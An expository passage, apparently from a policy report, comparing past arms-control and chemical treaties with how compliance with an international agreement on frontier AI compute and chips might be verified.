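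The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and its 2010 successor, New START, limited long-range weapons. New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, but the host country could cover the warheads to hide their design.

The United States and Russia disagreed about how to count even these weapons. *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays Moscow's complaint that the United States had wrongly excluded 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 bombers from the count by classing them as "converted". CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that the treaty also left out shorter-range nuclear weapons and some of Russia's exotic new ones.

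### After New START

New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying it could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while the West was supporting Ukraine. Both countries had once considered these visits safe, so the trade-off can evidently worsen when relations deteriorate. By then the two sides had abandoned the INF Treaty and agreements on surveillance flights and conventional forces in Europe, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

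New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Putin had offered to respect the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump said the offer sounded "like a good idea" but never formally responded, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires* (2026). Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. China says the United States and Russia, with more than 5,000 warheads each, should make large cuts before asking it to limit its arsenal of just over 600.

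At first, new talks seemed likely. Lewis and Stein discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). But Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said any extension would have to be formal (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). In late September he was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

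In November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen for the first leader-level talks on nuclear arms control since the expiry. Kang reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they agreed a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration set no dates and created no mechanism for this dialogue, according to Rotativo's *Una guerra nuclear no puede ganarse, firman China, EU y Rusia* (2026).

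Coe and Vaynman's theory explains only part of this failure. The two countries already had an inspection method that had worked for years, and Putin's offer did not require a better one. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before it makes sense to ask how to enforce one. Better ways of monitoring AI would likewise achieve little if Washington or Beijing did not want limits.

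### Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, limits who may have nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep theirs, but had to pursue negotiations towards disarmament. All other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they could use nuclear technology for civilian purposes and gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs either.

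The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that these countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It aims to detect the loss of roughly enough material for one bomb, which is about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the material is in a form suitable for a weapon, the agency tries to detect the loss within a month, before anyone can finish a bomb.

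In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves some of the credit, although American and Soviet pressure and protection also persuaded allies to do without their own weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

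The trade-off was milder here because inspectors mainly visited civilian plants and worked for an international agency. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could in principle avoid the trade-off by revealing only whether a state was complying. Both sides would need to trust that the third party was impartial and free of spies, and Iraq had good reason to doubt this of the UN teams. Inspectors who visit only declared sites can also miss secret ones. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large Iraqi weapons programme that routine visits had not revealed, and the IAEA later introduced an optional agreement giving inspectors wider access.

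### Breakout time and the Iran deal

*Breakout time* is how long a party would need to obtain what an agreement forbids once it decided to. For a nuclear programme, it usually means the time needed to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, though building the bomb would take longer.

In 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. The six countries wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, and keep it there for ten years. If inspectors took a month to notice a breakout, the six would have eleven months to respond instead of one or two. Iran received relief from economic sanctions in exchange.

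The breakout time depended largely on two quantities, the first of which was the number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Making one bomb's worth from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 units of enrichment work, and each of Iran's basic centrifuges did a little under one unit a year. Iran had installed nearly 20,000 centrifuges, but the agreement allowed it to enrich uranium with only 5,060. That many would need about a year to enrich enough for one bomb, and four times as many would need about three months.

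The second was the stock of uranium that Iran had already enriched. Enriching uranium to about 4%, the level used in reactor fuel, takes roughly two thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Iran therefore had to cut its stock from about 10,000 kilograms to 300 and keep it at or below 3.67% purity. An AI agreement would also have to account for what developers already have. A developer that stopped training just below a forbidden capability might need only a few weeks to cross the limit, even if it bought few or no new chips.

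Inspectors closely monitored Iran's reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics called this a serious gap. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspecting the bases could have revealed targets for an American attack, so Iran might have refused any agreement that required it. Monitoring without access to the bases could still be enough, because a bomb required enriched uranium as well as explosives.

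The Iran nuclear agreement broke down after the United States withdrew, not because inspectors missed a secret bomb. Trump pulled out in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the main nuclear limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021, which is almost all the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade uranium. By 2024 American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in one or two weeks. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, after which inspectors could not account for its most highly enriched uranium. In November 2026 a war in Iran was on the agenda at a summit in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic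 summit* (2026).

Many sceptics of arms control worry that the United States will stay in agreements too long. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that Washington avoids confronting violations in order to protect the diplomatic process, and keeps complying long after its opponents have stopped. The INF Treaty supports this argument, since the United States withdrew five years after accusing Russia of violating it. But the United States was the first to leave the nuclear agreement with Iran, so its rivals also have reason to ask whether an AI agreement would survive a change of president.

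### A ban that nobody checked

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The United States had already renounced them in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and did not want poorer countries to acquire a cheap alternative. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

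The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded a secret weapons programme, much of it inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

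Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections could expose secrets of its biological defence programme and its companies, yet would fail to catch cheaters. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, so inspectors would have had to examine it closely. Inspectors would face a similar problem in a data centre that trained both medical models and hacking agents.

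### How well the nuclear analogy fits AI

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find that non-proliferation combined with norms on use is the only multilateral arrangement with a strong precedent for controlling a powerful military technology. They think it may be a necessary foundation for governing AI. Under this arrangement, the United States and China could continue to develop frontier models while preventing their spread through measures such as export controls. This might appeal to both because neither would have to give up its own models.

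But such an arrangement would leave the two main competitors free to race. The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads when the NPT took effect in 1970 and about 70,000 in 1986, most of them American or Soviet. Emery-Xu and colleagues also point out that the IAEA's monitoring applies mainly to regional powers, and that great powers have not submitted to anything as invasive. Monitoring AI could be even harder where it overlaps with hacking, because a cyber weapon, unlike a missile, loses much of its value once an opponent knows about it.

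More worryingly for advocates of pacing, Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The agreements above broadly fit this pattern. The naval powers could still build cruisers, the countries that renounced biological weapons included the nuclear powers, and both superpowers kept longer-range missiles under the INF Treaty. A country that gave up the most capable AI might have nothing comparable. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider an international monopoly, similar to the authority in the Baruch Plan. It would require less invasive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty. They conclude that it is too soon to know which approach is most feasible.

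Others doubt that non-proliferation could work for long. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, whereas a nuclear bomb will always need uranium or plutonium. They suggest that steering AI towards forms that help defenders may be more feasible than restricting what it can do. They also cite Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who called non-proliferation "the wrong approach to AI misuse" in the title of an article. These objections are strongest against a permanent ban. Keeping a capability scarce for two years could still be worthwhile if hospitals and power companies used the time to improve their defences.

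Like AI, other technologies have civilian uses that make limits costly. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications to some degree. States could avoid having to distinguish them by restricting both. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the powers between the world wars could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easy to verify and would have kept armies from using them. Nobody would have accepted the cost. A ban on all large data centres would similarly be easier to verify than a ban on certain training runs, but far more expensive.

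The danger of losing control of AI gives rivals a reason for restraint that nuclear powers largely lacked, but it may not be enough. The Soviet Union continued its biological programme even after the deaths in Sverdlovsk. The table compares AI with the technologies in these agreements.

| Feature | Earlier agreements | Frontier AI | Effect on an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable objects | Battleships, missile silos and centrifuges | Chips and data centres, but not algorithms or capabilities | It is easier to limit computing than what developers achieve with it |
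| Civilian value | Little for missiles, much for reactors and aircraft | Very high, often from the same models and chips | Limits must be narrow, or they will be costly |
| Number of builders | Five naval powers in 1922, nine nuclear states today | A small group of frontier developers, mostly in two countries | A few governments could start without waiting for the rest |
| Speed of change | Years to build a battleship | Often months between major models | Inspectors have to work faster and update the limits |
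| Ease of copying | A stolen bomb design is useless without nuclear material | A thief with the weights needs only enough chips to run the model | Members have to protect their models from theft |
| Harm to the builder | Usually small in peacetime, with exceptions such as Sverdlovsk | Possibly catastrophic if the developer loses control | Rivals share a reason for restraint if both believe in the danger |

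## How treaties have bound private industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds private companies, as a treaty on frontier AI would have to. So does the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The INF Treaty mainly concerned governments' own missiles, but it also put Soviet inspectors outside a privately run factory in Utah.

### From the treaty to the company

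The text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each member to pass a law making it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention forbids to states. Companies must also declare what they do with certain chemicals. Their government forwards the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which sends inspectors to check some of them. If a company breaks the rules, its government has to prosecute it. If it doesn't, the other members can suspend the government's rights in the organisation or take the matter to the United Nations.

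An implementing law can come late or weaken the treaty. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress passed the implementing law only in October 1998, and inspectors did not reach American chemical companies until 2000. *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* explains that the law lets the government demand declarations and access from private companies. But the law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. During a similar three-year delay, AI developers could train several generations of models without inspection.

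Courts can narrow the law further. Federal prosecutors used the American act against a woman who spread toxic chemicals on the car door and mailbox of her husband's lover. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because it did not believe Congress meant the act to cover a local assault. An AI company facing a large fine would have good lawyers to argue that its model fell outside the law's definitions.

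### A chemical plant under inspection

Suppose an American factory uses 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make ink for ballpoint pens. A chemist can turn thiodiglycol into mustard gas in one step. The convention sorts such chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. The table gives the American rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*.

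| Category | Typical contents | Yearly amount that opens a site to inspection | Longest routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nerve agents and other weapons with few peaceful uses | More than 100 grams | No general limit |
| Schedule 2 | Close precursors of weapons, made in modest quantities | More than 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Former weapons and precursors that industry makes in bulk | More than 200 tonnes | 24 hours |
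| Other organic chemicals | Ordinary products of plants that could also make weapons | More than 200 tonnes | 24 hours |

Thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2, with a threshold of 10 tonnes, so inspectors may visit the ink factory. Early each year the company reports how much it used the year before, and each autumn how much it expects to use the next year. The OPCW visits new Schedule 2 sites above the threshold and returns more often to those that pose a higher risk. It chooses partly at random which bulk chemical plants to inspect. American regulations (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021) allow at most 20 inspections a year of Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites nationwide.

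The US government receives at least 48 hours' notice of a Schedule 2 inspection and asks the factory for its consent. If the company refuses, officials seek a warrant. They also offer to help the factory prepare, because inspectors might see things that are valuable to competitors. Inspectors get *managed access*, which means they see enough to answer their questions while the host hides the rest. The convention uses the term mainly for inspections of suspected violators, but routine visits work in much the same way. Staff can cover equipment, log off computers, black out irrelevant parts of documents and plan a route that avoids sensitive areas. The company has to say in advance what is confidential, because officials do not protect secrets it hasn't pointed out.

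The inspectors first hear a briefing of up to three hours and tour the site with American escorts. They then check that the factory makes no Schedule 1 chemicals and that nobody has diverted the thiodiglycol. If the factory began the year with 4 tonnes, bought 16 and used 15, it should have 5 tonnes left. If its tanks hold only 4.9, the staff have to explain the missing 100 kilograms, perhaps as waste or as residue in the drums. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* also lists things that might suggest weapons work, such as armed guards, decontamination equipment and blast-proof walls. Many American plants have these for ordinary safety reasons and need to be ready to explain them.

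Before leaving, the inspectors give the American officials a draft of their findings, and the factory can help correct mistakes. The leaders of both teams sign the draft. The OPCW sends the government a final report about two weeks after the inspectors return to The Hague, and the factory gets a copy. The factory's records stay on site unless it agrees otherwise. Managed access suits this factory because its secrets are mostly about how it makes ink, while the inspectors mainly want to know how much thiodiglycol it used.

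### Why the chemical industry helped

The convention covers commercial plants because their owners could quickly convert them to make weapons, as FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* explains. Companies therefore knew that any serious treaty would require inspections of their plants. They could oppose it or help write rules they could accept. In the late 1980s, companies in several countries let governments hold trial inspections at working plants, which showed negotiators what inspectors needed to see and which secrets they might expose. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives publicly supported a ban on chemical weapons.

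Chemical companies had good commercial reasons to support the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iraq had made chemical weapons partly with materials and equipment from Western suppliers, and the industry did not want the public to associate it with poison gas. By taking part in the negotiations, it could also press for limits on how often inspectors came and what they could take away. Companies in countries that stayed out risked losing trade, because members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members after April 2000. In 1997 the American industry's trade association warned that failing to ratify could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports. The industry had little to lose from the ban, since hardly any of its profits came from chemical weapons.

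### What the inspectors have and have not achieved

Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. This is the convention's greatest success, but it shows little about how treaties can control private industry, because governments owned the weapons.

The OPCW now spends more of its effort on industry. In 2024 it met its target of 200 industrial inspections and carried out its 500th in China, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. By the end of that year, 88 countries had declared relevant facilities or activities for 2023, but only 77% of them had done so on time (OPCW, 2025).

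Inspectors visit few plants in any given year. Britain's implementing law covers universities as well as companies, and officials collect information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). In 2025, 66 organisations declared large-scale production of ordinary organic chemicals. Inspectors visited three such sites and left no issues unresolved. A roughly one-in-twenty chance of inspection may be enough for an ink manufacturer, which has little reason to make mustard gas, but it would not deter a company that expected to earn billions by cheating.

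For more serious suspicions, the convention allows *challenge inspections*. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory. The accused government cannot refuse, but it can delay entry for several days and then use managed access. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that did so might have to reveal how it had learned of the site, would probably face a demand to inspect one of its own sites in return, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. It may also be reluctant to use an untried procedure.

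Governments have caused the worst failures of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But according to Alchempro's *OPCW addresses chemical weapons concerns in Syria* (2024), the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, said in December 2024 that Syria had still not declared its whole programme and that chemical weapons had been used there several times. The other members had suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, years after the attacks.

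Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile. The next year, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Only after the attack did members of the Chemical Weapons Convention add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, its list of the most tightly controlled chemicals. Using one was already illegal, because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, even if it is not listed. An AI treaty would need a similar general ban, because new kinds of model would appear faster than negotiators could list them.

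### The Montreal Protocol

Unlike the chemical weapons ban, the Montreal Protocol phased out products that companies were selling at a profit. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. The American company DuPont was the largest producer. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation.

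Under the modest original agreement, members would freeze CFC production at 1986 levels. They would also cut consumption by 20% by June 1994 and by another 30% by June 1999 (Los Angeles Times, *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*). They kept tightening the agreement as the science became more alarming. Wealthy countries eventually agreed to stop producing CFCs by 1996, with a few exemptions, and poorer countries by 2010. Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 deal partial and in many ways unsatisfactory, and argues that the later revisions made it effective.

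Two other features persuaded countries to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect, and later stopped importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out to take business from members would have lost some of its best customers. Poorer countries had ten more years to comply, and from 1990 a fund financed by wealthier members covered the extra cost of converting their factories. China and India joined after members agreed to create the fund.

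Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their own figures, and there are no plant inspectors like the OPCW's. Scientists can still check the total by measuring the air. In 2018, scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and much of it was later traced to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities acted.

### Why DuPont changed sides

Smith (1998) describes how DuPont led the industry's opposition to further controls until the mid-1980s, then lobbied for a binding international agreement between 1986 and 1988. Greenpeace's critical history *Du Pont* emphasises that the company told Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". The two accounts are compatible, because foreign producers could have taken DuPont's customers if the United States had acted alone, but an international limit would have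 applied to those producers too.

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, attribute DuPont's support for an international limit on CFCs largely to its economic interests. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and a limit would create a market for more profitable alternatives. The discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation also put pressure on the company. But Glas, who represented DuPont, writes in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company's position followed the best available science.

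The science does seem to explain when DuPont finally decided to stop making CFCs. In early March 1988 its chairman said the company did not intend to stop. Three weeks later it announced that it would, after scientists had reported that ozone levels over some heavily populated parts of the United States and Europe had fallen by as much as 3% since 1969, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. But DuPont had backed an international agreement before this report, when the commercial reasons for doing so were stronger than the scientific ones.

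The Montreal Protocol worked partly because it created demand for CFC substitutes, which in 1986 were still mostly a possibility. The *DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues* (1986) estimated that DuPont could introduce alternatives in volume in about five years, but said that neither the market nor regulation gave it an incentive to do so. The substitutes were more expensive, so few customers would have bought them while CFCs remained legal.

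How fast each industry could change still depended on whether a chemical substitute was available. Makers of American food packaging switched quickly because a slightly more expensive substitute was ready. But an early review by the UN Environment Programme found that nobody was testing a substitute for use in some low-temperature refrigeration. Treaty members also allowed CFCs in asthma inhalers for years after the general ban. Substitutes made a phase-out affordable, and the limits made companies develop and sell them. The trade rules and the fund brought in countries whose companies had no profitable alternative of their own.

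### Soviet inspectors in Utah

The INF Treaty let each superpower station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for up to 13 years. The Soviet Union chose a plant in Magna, Utah, where the Hercules Corporation had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the inspectors could watch the exits day and night and patrol the perimeter but could not enter the plant.

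Hercules was still making other rocket motors there, and 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out each week. Before the first 22 inspectors arrived in July 1988, the company and the US government put up a double fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around the area. They also built a single road that all vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile or its longest stage had to use. The inspectors could stop a vehicle whose cargo was longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres, and measure what was inside. They had no right to inspect anything too small to be a banned missile stage.

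This protected most of the company's secrets without hiding what the Soviets needed to know. American escorts watched the inspectors at all times and confirmed their measurements, and Hercules trained its employees in security. The treaty barred inspectors from disclosing what they learned without their own government's permission, but they could still report it to Moscow. Some Americans expected the inspectors to spy. The Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* repeated a defector's claim that earlier Soviet visitors to American aircraft plants had collected metal filings with sticky soles on their shoes.

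Other companies received short visits. General Dynamics had four hours' notice before a Soviet team inspected its plant in San Diego. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment*, if the company refused to open a box, an American took two photos of it with a Soviet-owned camera, and both governments could examine the photos later. The Defense Department reimbursed the company for its costs.

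American inspectors had the same rights at a missile factory in Votkinsk, in the Urals, where they used an X-ray machine to tell permitted missiles from banned ones. Soviet officials raised concerns about the machine's safety and the storage of its recordings, and in March 1990 they let three missiles leave without a scan. The US government protested, experts from both countries spent five days at the factory, and by the end of the month the machine was running under revised procedures. The Federation of American Scientists describes this as the only major incident in the first three years. The treaty had already authorised the machine, but the governments still had to agree on how to handle its data.

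### A developer and a cloud provider

If the United States and China agreed to ban training runs above a certain amount of compute, and to require notice of any run that comes close, each would need an implementing law covering the developers that train models and the cloud providers that rent them chips. The table shows how a chemical company's duties might translate to these businesses.

| | Frontier developer | Cloud provider |
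|---|---|---|
| What it declares | Large training runs, past and planned, with the compute and data centres used | Large data centres, the number and type of their chips, and customers who rent a lot of compute |
| What inspectors see | Training schedules, records of compute and the staff who can explain them | The buildings and chips, electricity records and the rentals of large customers |
| What stays hidden | Model weights, code, training data and methods | Small customers' identities and the contents of everyone's files |

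Inspectors could check a data centre's accounts much as they check an ink factory's. A data centre with 100,000 chips can provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If declared training, customers' rentals, repairs and idle time account for only 69 million, the provider would have to explain the other 3 million. Inspectors could also compare companies' declarations. If a provider says it rented a developer 30 million chip-hours and the developer declares 20 million, at least one of them is wrong. But matching totals would show only how much compute a company used, so a developer could still train a banned model and record the work as answering customers' questions.

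Companies might accept this for some of the same reasons that chemical manufacturers and DuPont did. Member countries could refuse to sell advanced chips or rent large amounts of compute to companies elsewhere, so a company that stayed out would lose access to the equipment it needs. The law would also hold a developer's rivals in both countries to the same limit, without most of the antitrust risk of a private agreement. Chip designers such as Nvidia would be harder to persuade, because they would probably sell fewer chips.

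The agreement could start without every country. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that only small groups of countries will be able to manage some aspects of AI, at least at first. Countries with many data centres but no frontier developer could join later in return for chips or access to models, much as the ozone fund rewarded poorer countries for giving up CFCs.

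### Where the comparison fails

Chemical companies gave up nothing they wanted to sell, and DuPont replaced CFCs with products it expected to be more profitable. Investors in a frontier AI developer are paying for the models that a treaty would restrict, and the developer has no safer substitute to sell. Developers are therefore likely to resist a strict limit much more strongly than chemical companies did, unless they fear the danger themselves.

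Inspections of AI companies are also more likely to expose trade secrets than inspections of chemical companies. A chemical inspector can count tonnes of thiodiglycol without learning the recipe for the ink it goes into. An inspector checking whether a model is dangerous may have to test it and learn how the company trained it, which is what competitors and foreign intelligence services most want to know. A limit on compute avoids some of this problem, but only because inspectors enforcing it don't examine what the model can do.

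Monitoring a single gate in a fence worked in Utah because a rocket motor is several metres long, but a company can send a model's weights through a network cable, and a thief can carry them out on a small drive. Yearly declarations would also be too infrequent, since a developer could finish a training run between two declarations.

The small number of frontier developers makes this last problem easier to solve. The OPCW cannot station people permanently at thousands of chemical plants, but an AI inspectorate could keep a team at each of the largest developers and data centres, as the superpowers did at Magna and Votkinsk. This would make it much harder for companies to cheat, so a government that wanted to cheat would have more reason to use its own secret data centre, much as Syria left part of its chemical programme out of its declarations. Finding it would probably require a challenge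 inspection, which some government would have to be willing to request.

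## Checking compliance with an AI agreement

The evidence inspectors should look for depends on what an agreement limits. If it caps the number of chips a country may hold, they should look for chips that are missing from a register or kept at an undeclared site. If it caps the size of training runs, they should look for computing time that a developer cannot account for. If it caps capability, they need a test result and proof that the developer uses the model it submitted for testing.

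A limit on using AI for AI research would be harder to enforce. A model that writes code for its own developer does much the same computation as one that writes code for a customer, so inspectors would need records of who asked for the work and why. Safety practices may leave no trace in the hardware. If a developer has promised to test every new model before its staff use it, inspectors have to rely on documents and on employees willing to say whether the tests took place.

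*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. A state has to confirm that its rival did the work it declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that its known data centres did nothing else, and that it has no hidden ones. A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks.

### The methods and their readiness

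Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cover many of the same methods. They assume the cheat is a government that might spend billions of dollars on evading inspection, so inspectors face a much harder test than a company's auditor usually does. The table combines the two studies. The waiting times are Scher and Thiergart's estimates for the case where governments want the method to work.

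| Method | What it detects | What a rival could learn | Readiness | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and supply-chain counts | Chips that disappear between the factory and the data centre | Who owns how many chips, and where | Under a year for a register | Chip makers, chip owners and their governments |
| Data-centre inspections | Missing, extra or altered chips at declared sites | The site's size, layout and security | Under a year, or up to two for permanent monitoring | Cloud providers and the host government |
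| Features built into chips | Where a chip is and what work it does | Models and code, if the security fails | Two to four years for location, probably longer for the rest | Chip makers |
| Devices beside chips | Work that differs from what the developer declared | Whatever a hidden function in the device could collect | Two to three years for the simplest sealed version | Cloud providers and both governments |
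| Re-running samples of work | False accounts of how a developer made or used a model | Models, code and data, if the shared facility leaks | Needs more research and a facility both sides trust | Developers |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any breach that staff know about | Trade secrets, if the questions stray | Almost immediately | Developers, and governments willing to let staff talk |
| Intelligence | Any breach, including hidden sites | Whatever the spies can find | Already in use | Nobody |

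Scher and Thiergart propose a register that tracks chips from the factory onwards, instead of relying on a search for secret data centres, because a lost chip is very hard to find again. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones, and three companies make the special memory they need. But millions of unregistered chips are already in use, and governments would have to find those through declarations, sales records and inspections.

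**Inspections.** Inspectors would count a random sample of a site's chips, check their serial numbers and install cameras to make sure none leave. Managed access should be fairly easy here, since inspectors can count chips without seeing what they compute. The obstacle is political, because the host has to let foreigners into buildings it may regard as military assets.

**Monitoring built into chips.** A chip could respond to signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show roughly where it was. Other built-in features could produce a signed record of the code and data the chip used. This would give inspectors the clearest view of any method, but only if nobody can tamper with the chip, which Baker and colleagues doubt. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component, and leading chip companies rarely invite outside experts to attack their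 products. Security flaws in hardware are also hard to repair, and replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

**Devices beside chips.** Separate monitoring devices avoid some of the problems of building monitoring into the AI chip itself, because engineers can add them to existing chips and design them purely for security. One version is a sealed box that holds the AI chip and a small monitoring processor, and destroys the chip if someone opens it. Both governments would have to trust that the box had no hidden back door.

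Scher and Thiergart also suggest a simpler measure, restricting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Large training runs require chips to exchange far more data than answering written questions does. A group with slow outside connections could therefore keep serving customers but could not efficiently join a large run. The restriction needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. Scher and Thiergart think it may be among the most effective options if governments need one soon. But it would hamper legitimate services that send images or video, and a change in training methods could make it useless.

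**Re-running work.** A developer would keep records of its training, and inspectors would choose segments at random and repeat them in a secure data centre that both sides trust. The inspecting side would control the machines, the developer's side would control what leaves the building, and the result could be as little as a yes or a no. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is

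1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. This assumes that a check always recognises a false record, which is optimistic because AI computations do not always repeat exactly and a developer might fabricate records that pass. Researchers are still working on both problems.

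Baker and colleagues consider staff the most readily available source of evidence. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini names 1,254, and any of them might reveal a violation. If inspectors regularly met employees in private, a government would find it harder to keep a potential informant away from them. But a state could restrict a secret project to a few people it trusts and watches, and such a project will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

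Registers, inspectors and informants could therefore be in place within about a year of an agreement. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get around the technical methods until much more research has been done on them.

### Could anyone find 10,000 chips?

Suppose that a country trains a forbidden model at an undeclared site with 10,000 chips. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of this. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and the total is

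10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ computing operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The site could therefore produce a model comparable to GPT-4 with the methods of that time, and a better one with today's methods.

The building would need about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). That is roughly what 8,000 American homes use, and nearly all of it turns into heat. The building might cover only 2,000 square metres, but it would need large cooling equipment that few buildings of its size have.

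Satellites would have a good chance of spotting this equipment if nobody had tried to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. The example is right at this 10 MW limit, which comes from a single study using public images. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

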